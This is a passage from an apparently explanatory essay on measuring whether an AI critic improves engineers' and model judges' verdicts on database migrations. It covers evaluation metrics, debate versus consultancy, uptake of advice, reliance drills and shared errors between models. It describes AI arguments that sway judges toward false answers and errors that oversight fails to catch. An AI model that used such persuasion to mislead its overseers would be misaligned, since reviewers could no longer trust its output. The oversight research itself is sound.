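Their alternative is to prompt a model to argue for the right answer and, separately, for the wrong one. They record the probability the judge gives the model's side each time, then subtract the logarithm of the second probability from the logarithm of the first. If the judge gives 0.8 when the model argues for the right answer and 0.6 when it argues for the wrong one, the score is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero. The migration team can apply this by looking separately at how the engineer treats sound and faulty migrations, because the average can hide a judge who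 can't tell them apart.

### Four scores for the same verdicts

Suppose the audit sample has 100 migrations, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty, and the engineer working alone gives these verdicts. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Sound | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer accepts** | 76 | 10 |
| **Engineer rejects** | 4 | 10 |

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right, here (76 + 10)/100 = 0.86.

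*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the engineer's success rates on sound and on faulty migrations. The engineer accepts 95% of the sound ones and rejects 50% of the faulty ones, so the score is 0.725.

*Youden's J* is the acceptance rate for sound migrations minus the acceptance rate for faulty ones, here 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. It equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, so the two measures rank judges in the same order. J is zero when a judge accepts sound and faulty migrations at the same rate.

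*Macro-F1* takes more work. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines how often that verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct verdicts of that kind}}{2 \times \text{correct verdicts of that kind} + \text{all errors}}$$

For acceptance this is 152/166 = 0.916, and for rejection it is 20/34 = 0.588. Macro-F1 is their average, 0.752.

Now add three other ways of handling the same migrations.

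| Procedure | False acceptances | False rejections | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 10 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.725 | 0.45 | 0.752 |
| Engineer with critic | 4 | 12 | 0.84 | 0.825 | 0.65 | 0.781 |
| Critic alone | 4 | 8 | 0.88 | 0.850 | 0.70 | 0.825 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.444 |

The critic lowers the engineer's accuracy by two points but raises macro-F1 by three and balanced accuracy by ten. Accepting everything gets a respectable accuracy of 0.80, but on J it gets the lowest score possible for a judge that isn't actively misleading.

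Accuracy and macro-F1 also depend on how common faults are. If only 5% of migrations were faulty, and the engineer still caught the same share of faulty ones and accepted the same share of sound ones, accuracy would rise to 0.93, which is below the 0.95 from accepting every migration. Macro-F1 would fall to 0.68. Balanced accuracy and J would stay the same.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge to compare how often different models misbehave. The difference a judge measures between two models' rates of misbehaviour is, on average, the true difference multiplied by J, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A judge with a J of 0.6 would shrink a real ten-point difference to six points. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best,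 compared with 71% for macro-F1 and 68% for accuracy.

That is a good argument for their purpose, but the migration team needs to decide what to do with each migration. The argument doesn't imply that the two kinds of error do equal harm.

### The dispute over macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy makes judges agreeable, and accuracy rewards agreement when most outputs are right. Elasky and colleagues give the example of an Opus judge that always agrees with the consultant, which would score 60.8% for accuracy but only 0.378 for macro-F1. (They write as if the real judge did this, but by the paper's own error rates it rejected about 14% of the grids.)

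Julian Michael, who has worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in the comments on their post that macro-F1 might be biased the other way. Suppose half the answers are right and the judge guesses at random in both settings, accepting 50% of answers after debate and 90% after consultancy. Macro-F1 is higher after debate only because the verdicts are more evenly split. Michael put the two scores at 0.50 and 0.18. The second should be about 0.40, but that is still lower than the score for debate.

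The authors replied by calculating how much of their result such a bias could explain. A random judge that accepts a share *a* of outputs, when a share *s* are right, has an F1 for acceptance of 2*sa*/(*s* + *a*), and the formula for rejection is similar. On the larger Qwen pairing's code problems, 73.7% of the programs were right, and the judge accepted 79.0% of them after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Random judges with those acceptance rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The bias therefore accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference between the real judge's scores.

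They also recalculated the gains of debate over consultancy with other scores. These are the five pairings that they count as successes.

| Critic and judge | Task | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +13.1 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +14.3 | +7.6 |
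| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +15.5 | +6.3 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +6.4 | +5.8 | +5.0 |

All five gains remain statistically significant on every score, so Michael's objection doesn't overturn the finding that debate beat consultancy, but it does matter for the size of the effect. The larger Qwen pairing's gain on mathematics looks as big as its gain on code in macro-F1, but less than half as big in balanced accuracy. The paper gives the random-judge calculation only for code, though it would have been most useful for mathematics.

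### Putting a price on each error

Accuracy treats a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy is a special case of a score that weights each type of error by how bad it is, and argue that equal weights are rarely realistic.

Balanced accuracy also gives the two kinds of error different weights, though this is easier to miss. In the invented sample, each faulty migration is one of 20 and each sound one is one of 80, so a false acceptance lowers the score as much as four false rejections do. If 5% of migrations were faulty, the ratio would be 19 to 1, and nobody at the company chose either ratio. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) criticize Youden's J for the same reason,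 since missing a disease and treating a healthy patient are almost never equally serious.

The alternative is to choose the price openly. If one false acceptance does as much harm as *r* false rejections, the total cost of a set of verdicts is

$$\text{cost} = r \times \text{false acceptances} + \text{false rejections}$$

To find *r*, the team can ask the people who would deal with the consequences how many sound migrations they would send back to stop one faulty migration from going live. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar exercise for a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common rule is to perform extensive surgery when the risk is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries gave answers ranging from 1.5 to 19 unnecessary operations. The migration team should probably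 expect a range of answers too, and check whether its conclusion holds across that range.

| Cost in false rejections | *r* = 1 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 10 | *r* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 14 | 44 | 104 | 204 |
| Engineer with critic | 16 | 28 | 52 | 92 |
| Critic alone | 12 | 24 | 48 | 88 |
| Accept everything | 20 | 80 | 200 | 400 |
| Reject everything | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The critic avoids six false acceptances and causes eight extra false rejections, so it is worth using if *r* exceeds 8/6, or about 1.3. If the engineers' answers range from 3 to 15, the team doesn't need to agree on a single value, because the whole range is above that threshold.

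The last row is easy to forget, but at *r* = 10, the engineer alone does more harm than a rule that rejects every migration, which in practice means not letting the coding model write them. Above *r* = 17, the engineer with the critic also does more harm than that rule, however large the lift. Medical researchers require a test to beat both "treat all" and "treat none". *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* applies this standard to screening patients for opioid misuse.

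The sum should also include the assistant's own cost. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues estimate about 1.6 cents per program for the judge alone, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with a full debate. These model costs are small, but an engineer's time spent reading notes may be expensive.

It is harder to decide how much each kind of error should count when the verdicts serve as training rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model a common training method in which a language model attempts a task several times and the attempts with above-average rewards become more likely. The expected advantage of a good attempt over a bad one is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, errors slow the learning but don't change its end result, and if J is negative, the model gets steadily worse. They found the same reversal when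 they trained a small model to write Python using artificially corrupted rewards.

In this model, the two error rates reduce J equally, which seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' view that false acceptances do more damage in training. The disagreement may depend on whether the judge's errors are random, as the model assumes. If a judge consistently accepts one kind of faulty migration, the coding model can learn to produce that kind, and the judge's measured error rate soon becomes out of date. For a team worried about this, evidence that false acceptances don't share a pattern is more reassuring than a low average rate.

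### Giving the unaided judge a fair chance

A team can also make an assistant look more helpful than it is by weakening the baseline. Sceptical instructions lowered the smaller Qwen judge's unaided score, which Elasky and colleagues discovered when they looked at correct programs that the judge had rejected even though the author model and critic had both endorsed them. In one case, the judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above prevented that.

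The simpler prompt that helped the Qwen judge lowered the gpt-oss judge's unaided score by 6.9 points, so shortening the instructions won't always fix the problem. If a team had tested the gpt-oss judge alone with the simpler prompt, then switched to the longer one when it added the critic, it would have credited the critic with a lift of 4.6 points, even though the critic made no detectable difference under either prompt.

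The team should put as much effort into prompting the unaided judge as the assisted one, trying several prompts for each and keeping the best. It should choose these prompts using cases outside the audit sample, because a prompt chosen for its score on the audit sample will look better than it is.

With human judges, the equivalent of a good prompt is mostly time and tools. If engineers spend forty minutes on a migration with the critic's notes and twenty without, the team can't tell whether the notes or the extra time helped. The engineers without the notes should have the same forty minutes, the same copy of the database and the same warning that some of the migrations would destroy data.

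## Measuring what the judge does with the advice

With a fair baseline, the team can trust its figure for lift, but very different ways of using the advice can produce the same figure. Suppose the audit sample contains 20 faulty migrations. The engineer catches 10 of them alone and 16 with the critic's notes. The critic alone also catches 16, made up of 9 of the engineer's 10 and 7 that the engineer missed. The engineer could therefore reach 16 by copying every one of the critic's verdicts, or by accepting 6 of its 7 useful objections and never giving up a correct verdict.

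The difference matters once the critic's accuracy changes. If the coding model starts making a kind of mistake that the critic overlooks, the first engineer will overlook it too, while the second may still catch it. To tell the two engineers apart, the team needs the critic's verdict on each labelled migration, as well as the engineer's verdicts with and without the notes.

### Four kinds of case

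The first two of those verdicts, compared with the truth, sort the cases into four cells.

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unaided judge right** | *a* | *b* |
| **Unaided judge wrong** | *c* | *d* |

The letters stand for shares of all cases, so they add up to 1. The unaided judge's accuracy is *a* + *b* and the assistant's is *a* + *c*. The assistant–judge gap in accuracy is therefore *c* − *b*.

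The judge then sees the advice and changes some verdicts. Let *u* be the share of cell *c* in which the judge moves to the right verdict, and *h* the share of cell *b* in which the judge gives up a right one. Together they describe the judge's *uptake* of good and bad advice. A judge may also abandon a verdict that the assistant shares, so let *r* be the share of cell *d* that the judge corrects and *s* the share of cell *a* that the judge spoils. The assisted judge's accuracy is *a*(1 − *s*) + *b*(1 − *h*) + *cu* + *dr*, and subtracting *a* + *b* gives

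$$\text{lift} = cu - bh + dr - as$$

The last two terms describe real events, though they may look odd. In Elasky and colleagues' tree-building example, the judge rejected a faulty program that it had accepted alone and that the critic had endorsed, which is a correction in cell *d*. Conversely, a critic could cause an error by approving a sound migration but listing so many small doubts that the engineer rejects it.

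A judge who always adopts the assistant's verdict has *u* = *h* = 1 and *r* = *s* = 0, so lift equals the gap, *c* − *b*.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice measure the same quantities under other names. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the usual formulas, which come from Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is *u*, and *relative self-reliance* is 1 − *h*, the share of cell *b* in which the person keeps their first verdict. Both leave out the cases where the first verdict and the advice agree, because an unchanged verdict in those cases can't show whether the person relied on the advice.

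The meaning of *over-reliance* is less settled. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), it means giving up a right verdict for wrong advice, which happens only in cell *b*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses it for accepting any wrong advice, which would include cell *d*. The narrower meaning is more useful here, because accepting wrong advice doesn't make the verdict worse if the judge would have been wrong anyway.

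The team should fill in the cells separately for sound and faulty migrations, because a verdict that changes from right to wrong on a faulty migration becomes a false acceptance.

### Whether the assistant has to beat the judge

In the two invented examples below, the unaided judge is right 75% of the time and never changes a verdict when the assistant agrees with it, so *r* and *s* are zero.

| | Weaker assistant | Stronger assistant |
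|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Only the judge right (*b*) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Only the assistant right (*c*) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Uptake of right advice (*u*) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Uptake of wrong advice (*h*) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lift | 0.070 − 0.030 = 0.040 | 0.045 − 0.040 = 0.005 |

An assistant five points worse than one judge improves that judge's verdicts by four points, while an assistant ten points better than a second judge improves the verdicts by only half a point. The second judge may pay more attention to the assistant's false alarms than to its correct objections, for example if the false alarms warn of lost customer data and the correct objections concern the order of two steps on line 300.

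With *r* and *s* at zero, the formula can also take this form:

$$\text{lift} = u(c - b) + b(u - h)$$

The first term is the gap, scaled by how much good advice the judge takes. The second term depends on whether the judge takes good advice more often than bad, which determines whether the assistant needs to be more accurate than the judge.

| How the judge treats advice | Must the assistant beat the judge? | Is beating the judge enough? |
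|---|---|---|
| Follows right and wrong advice equally often (*u* = *h*) | Yes | Yes |
| Follows right advice more often (*u* > *h*) | No | Yes |
| Follows wrong advice more often (*u* < *h*) | Yes | No |

So if the team knows nothing about *u* and *h*, an assistant that classifies better than the judge is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues propose leaving out any critic that doesn't classify better than the judge. This rule suits a judge who can't tell good advice from bad, but it discards some critics that would help a more discerning judge. The weaker assistant in the example helps as long as the judge follows less than about 47% of its wrong advice. If an assistant's evidence lets the judge correct errors in cell *d*, it can help whatever the size of the gap.

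The team can't work out the cells from the two accuracy figures. If the judge is right 75% of the time and the assistant 70%, *c* could be anything from 0, if the assistant is never right when the judge is wrong, to 0.25, if it always is. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a stronger result about parties who each give well-calibrated probabilities. Any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever is more confident. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that such failures are common, but it does mean that a guarantee against them requires data on how the parties' errors coincide, which the four cells begin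 to supply.

### What people have done with advice

The earlier experiments include good examples of a weaker assistant helping. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a standardised scale, but worse than the better of the two partners alone. It also describes a set of experiments in which people judged bird photographs and hotel reviews using the same interface and an AI that was equally accurate on both tasks.

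| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Gap | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | −8 | +9 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | +18 | +14 |

People alone got 19% of the birds wrong. Even if the AI was right about all of those birds and never misled anyone, people must have taken its right answer for nearly half of them, unless they also corrected errors that the AI shared. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That seems plausible, but some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of case, which would have made *u* and *h* easier to separate.

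Jain and colleagues found something similar with a more realistic task. Their fact-checking assistant's search results and quotations helped raters with the low-confidence sentences, where the assistant's own ratings were less accurate than the raters'. Splitting those cases by whether the assistant's rating was right shows more clearly how this evidence helped.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
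|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Only the eight-point gain is significant, so the safest reading is that the evidence helped in the first group and did no harm in the second. (The split is only approximate, because the weighted average of the two gains is almost six points, while the overall averages differ by four.) When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and ratings, they reached 86% where the assistant was right but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Showing raters two opposed arguments had no detectable effect in either group, perhaps because they ignored both arguments.

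Those low-confidence cases were part of a larger design in which the assistant judged the sentences on which it had high confidence and people judged the rest. When the human verdict was a majority vote of raters who saw the evidence, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to extend this success to 1,886 items from nine sources, including science questions, long documents and conversations with possible deception. More than 420 people took part, and the AI was GPT-5-mini. Dividing the items by confidence scored only 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone. One reason is that cell *b*, where people were right and the AI was wrong, held just 8.9% of items. The other is that the AI's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong,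 so it was a poor guide to which items to hand over.

They then gave people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where its confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. About two thirds of the gain came from people adopting correct answers. This is a real improvement, but it would do little for a team that keeps a human judge to catch the AI's mistakes.

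In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, November 2026), people seemed to do much better when they could talk to an AI. The study analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% by itself, still raised it by 16. People also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer alone, and the formula counts these improvements as corrections in cell *d*.

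Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people moved from a wrong answer to a right one on 25% of questions with Llama and 29% with GPT-4o, and from a right answer to a wrong one on 12.3% with Llama and 8.6% with GPT-4o. These estimates come from a statistical model rather than from observed changes of mind, and the differences between them don't exactly match the overall gains.

The same analysis gave a very different result for an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse with advice than without it. They also achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible if they had always known whether to trust the AI or themselves. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so conversation may not be the only cause of the difference. But the migration team's critic is closer to the older experiment, because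 it writes its notes once and takes no questions.

People in the older experiment varied almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in how well they judged. If a team tests only one or two engineers, their *u* and *h* may therefore be a poor guide to their colleagues'.

### Persuasion in debates

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that arguments can shift judges' views considerably without making them better at telling which claims are right. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading AI arguments. After a debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change. Comparing the two changes overstates debate's advantage because the debate group started ten points lower, but that group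 still finished about nine points higher.

With model judges, some shifts were larger than the averages show. Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to start from a true or a false general belief about each topic.

| Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy | Before consultancy | After | Before debate | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from a true belief | 92% | 75% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Starting from a false belief | 11% | 21% | 13.1% | 8.1% |
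| All verdicts | 51.5% | 48% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Consultancy turned many right verdicts wrong and corrected some wrong ones, while debate mostly strengthened the model's initial belief. In the bottom row, both procedures appear to have had little effect, so a team that recorded only the average would treat the two results as the same.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of presentation directly in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective story and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. None of the four devices had a significant effect by itself. The researchers had also kept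 only debates in which the device had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary arguments may well have a smaller effect.

Persuasive presentation raises both *u* and *h* in the formula. If both rise by an amount *k*, lift changes by *k*(*c* − *b*). Presenting the same analysis more convincingly therefore increases lift when the critic is more accurate than the engineer and reduces it when the critic is less accurate.

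### Predicting forms of assistance nobody has tried

An audit measures how judges respond to the assistance they were given, but a team may be considering other versions, such as showing the critic's view only when the critic is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates a single curve that predicts the accuracy of many such versions.

The curve, *V*(*x*), is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate *x* that the statement is true. The estimate must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements marked 0.7 are true. The predicted accuracy of a new procedure is the average of *V*(*x*) over the estimates people would see, weighted by how often each would appear. For statements the AI decides without a person, the average uses the AI's own accuracy, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, instead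 of *V*(*x*).

This works only if *x* is the only feature of the advice that affects people's accuracy. For example, people must do equally well with statements that the AI rates at exactly 0.7 and with a mix of 0.5s and 0.9s labelled 0.7. The curve is then a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that the designer doesn't need to know anything more about people's biases or effort.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI was completely unsure, at 0.5, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own research rather than to distrust of the AI. People also spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as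 certainly true than on those it rated at 0.5.

The researchers then tested five procedures on new participants. One, the traffic light, replaced the exact estimate with one of three values: 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. According to the curve, people's accuracy at those values was 73%, 64% and 79%, an average of 73.2% when weighted by how often each value would appear.

| Procedure | Expected from the first stage | Observed |
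|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People judge everything and see its estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything with a traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People judge everything without it | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five results were within 1.6 points of expectation, which is impressive given that the first stage had tried only the third procedure. Comparing the first two rows also shows that once the AI decided the cases it was confident about, giving people its estimates on the others added almost nothing.

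The predictions were furthest off for people working without the AI, who did better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think that statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, which breaks the assumption. The overlap was modest here, as people's assessments correlated with the AI's at 0.13 to 0.20, but with more overlap the method could fail badly. If a person and the AI knew exactly the same things, the person would have to guess on a statement the AI put at 0.5, but would be right every time on a mixture of certain truths and certain falsehoods that averaged 0.5.

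The migration team can't copy this method directly, because the first stage used 45,030 judgments and the team's critic supplies written notes rather than a calibrated probability. But the team could ask the critic for a confidence level and compare the assisted engineer's accuracy with the critic's at each level. If the engineer does worse than the critic wherever the critic reports high confidence, changing who decides those cases would probably help more than rewriting the notes.

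### Cheap tests of uptake

The simplest test is to split the assisted verdicts by whether the advice was right. The comparison must include the unaided judge on the same cases, because the cases the assistant gets wrong are often harder for everyone. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were about ten points less accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, so a drop of that size in the accuracy of assisted verdicts would not be evidence of over-reliance.

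*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why it can help to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. Explanations increased the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, and there was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

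To observe *u* and *h* directly, the team can record the engineer's verdict, show the notes and then ask for a final verdict. This is quick, but it may make the engineer look more independent than usual. Jain and colleagues cite earlier evidence that committing to an answer before seeing advice can reduce over-reliance. If the engineers will see the notes from the start in daily use, some of them should do so in the test. Different engineers can then supply the unaided verdicts, but the team will see only the net change in each group of cases, not which verdicts the notes changed.

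A good critic leaves few cases in cell *b* for this test. In the example with the stronger assistant, only five cases in a hundred would show whether the judge resists wrong advice. The team can create more by inserting deliberate mistakes into the advice. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose doing this as a regular exercise, similar to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. They define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone, so it is best to insert the mistakes into advice about work that the engineer is known to judge correctly. The organiser can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to argue for a false answer. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini attributes an abnormal heart sound to the wrong heart condition and adds a short, convincing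 explanation.

The planted mistake must be serious enough to matter but not so obvious that anyone would catch it. Hunter and colleagues also warn that a drill can cause harm if nobody stops it in time, and that people may become too suspicious of good advice afterwards. The migration team should run its drill on a copy of the database and tell the engineers about it when it ends. It should also mix the false notes with sound ones, because an engineer who ignores the critic will pass a drill that contains only false notes. Even then, the result applies only to planted mistakes, and a critic's natural errors may be harder to spot.

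The third test is to read a sample of the engineers' reasons, starting with cases where the notes changed a verdict. If a reason mentions something in the migration that the notes left out, that is fairly good evidence that the engineer worked independently. A reason that repeats the notes is ambiguous, since the engineer may have checked them and found nothing to add. Whoever reads the reasons should also check whether they are true, because the model judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments often appeared to verify their answers and still made mistakes when the critic did. Asking the engineers how confident they feel can't replace reading their reasons, as Recchia and colleagues' results showed.

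Reading can also reveal useful help that the cells misclassify. Jain and colleagues point out that their assistant sometimes reached a wrong rating from evidence that may have been good. If engineers keep finding faults by following up the critic's observations while rejecting its verdict, the team might do better to show them only the observations.

### Why shared mistakes stay hidden

When the judge and the assistant both approve a faulty migration, nothing prompts anyone to look again. The labels in an audit reveal these shared errors, but in daily use they look exactly like successes. They also limit how much the assistant can help. If none of the errors in cell *d* are corrected, the assisted judge's accuracy can't exceed 1 − *d*.

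The number of shared mistakes depends on how often each party errs and how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that both parties accept as

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. An engineer and a critic who each miss 30% of faulty migrations will both miss 9% if their errors are independent. A correlation of 0.3 raises that to 15.3%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to the full 30%.

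Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, with little evidence that harder questions explain this. If that trend continues, replacing both the critic and a model judge with more capable models could reduce the errors each makes but make the remaining ones harder to notice.

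Choosing a critic from a different model family may not reduce shared mistakes much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models, applying simple classifiers to each model's internal activity to detect whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate critic can therefore be a better choice than one selected only because its mistakes are different.

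Shared mistakes can also mislead a judge about how much checking has taken place. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from using it badly. In their model, people treat the AI's advice as independent even when it rests on evidence they have already seen, so they count that evidence twice. The resulting loss can exceed the value of the new information, in which case informative advice makes decisions worse. For example, if an engineer and a critic both rely on the same outdated description of a database, the critic's approval could persuade the engineer to skip a test that would have found the fault.

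When the judge is also a model, the team can detect some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two statements, exactly one of which must be true. For a migration, the statements might be "It keeps every customer record" and "It loses at least one customer record." If the critic and the judge each accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, the check finds nothing because their answers are consistent. In the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 11% were.

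When an engineer works with a critic, these cases may show up only in the labelled sample, so the team should read every case in cell *d*. Some may be labelling mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of model judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, though unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters may have contributed. If the database specialist confirms that the label is right, the team has found a fault that neither the engineer nor the critic can be relied on to catch, and it can write an automatic test for that fault before the next migration.

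## Drawing and labelling the audit sample

All these measurements depend on which migrations the team labels and whether the labels are right. Mistakes in either can make a good critic look useless, or the reverse, and labelling more cases in the same way doesn't correct them.

### From a list of cases to a set of labels

The team should first write down which migrations the critic will handle once it is deployed. These are probably all the migrations that the current version of the coding model proposes, including those that engineers reject. A list of the migrations that went live would be easier to find, but it would leave out most of the faults that engineers already catch.

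In the United States, makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans must similarly show that it improves radiologists' performance in the population it is meant for, according to the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). The test set must contain enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance in that subgroup, and the makers must specify their methods in advance.

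The team then draws cases from the list at random. If some kinds of migration are rare, the team can divide the list into groups, called *strata*, and draw at random within each one. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which simulates small labelling budgets on data that people have already annotated, gives an example with 20 strata. Each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, with a minimum of two, because one label isn't enough to estimate how much the cases within a stratum vary.

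Then the team freezes everything the judge will see, including the migration, the task description, the copy of the database and the critic's notes, so that the unaided and assisted judges work on the same cases. If the coding model rewrote a migration between the unaided and the assisted verdict, the team couldn't tell whether the notes or the rewrite had changed the engineer's verdict.

Some verdicts will be missing because a model times out or an engineer runs out of time. Elasky and colleagues compared formats only on problems with a valid verdict in every format, and excluded fewer than 5% of problems for technical failures. That is reasonable with hundreds of problems, but in a sample of forty migrations the missing cases may be the hardest. The team should decide beforehand how to count them, preferably as they would be treated in daily use. For example, if a migration with no verdict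 would wait for another engineer, it shouldn't count as accepted.

Finally, the specialist labels each migration without seeing the critic's notes or anyone's verdict. An experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows why this matters. The researchers asked 410 people to tag the themes in quotations from community discussions, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing. Some saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, and others saw only the quotation. Five people tagged each quotation, and a tag counted as correct if at least three of them chose it.

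People who saw the suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. When the researchers used those labels to grade the models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster. People did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often with suggestions than without, so the checks would not have exposed the problem. Those labels were a matter of interpretation, whereas a specialist who runs a migration on a copy of the live data is probably harder to sway. But a specialist who has read the critic's notes will know where to look, and may look less carefully everywhere else.

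When a specialist labels cases blind, the critic may find a real fault that the specialist missed, and the audit will then count a correct objection as a false alarm. To address this, the team can lock the blind labels and then have a second specialist review the disputed ones. That review should also include some randomly chosen undisputed cases, because if the team corrects labels only where the critic objected, every correction will favour the critic.

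### Labelling more of the likely failures

If few migrations are faulty, a random sample may contain almost no faults. The team can label more of the cases where it expects faults, as long as it knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

Suppose the coding model proposed 1,000 migrations last quarter, of which 100 delete or overwrite data. The team labels 40 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900. (The numbers are invented.)

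| | Delete or overwrite data | Other migrations |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | 100 | 900 |
| Labelled | 40 | 40 |
| Chance of selection | 0.40 | 0.044 |
| Weight of each labelled case | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Faulty | 16 | 2 |
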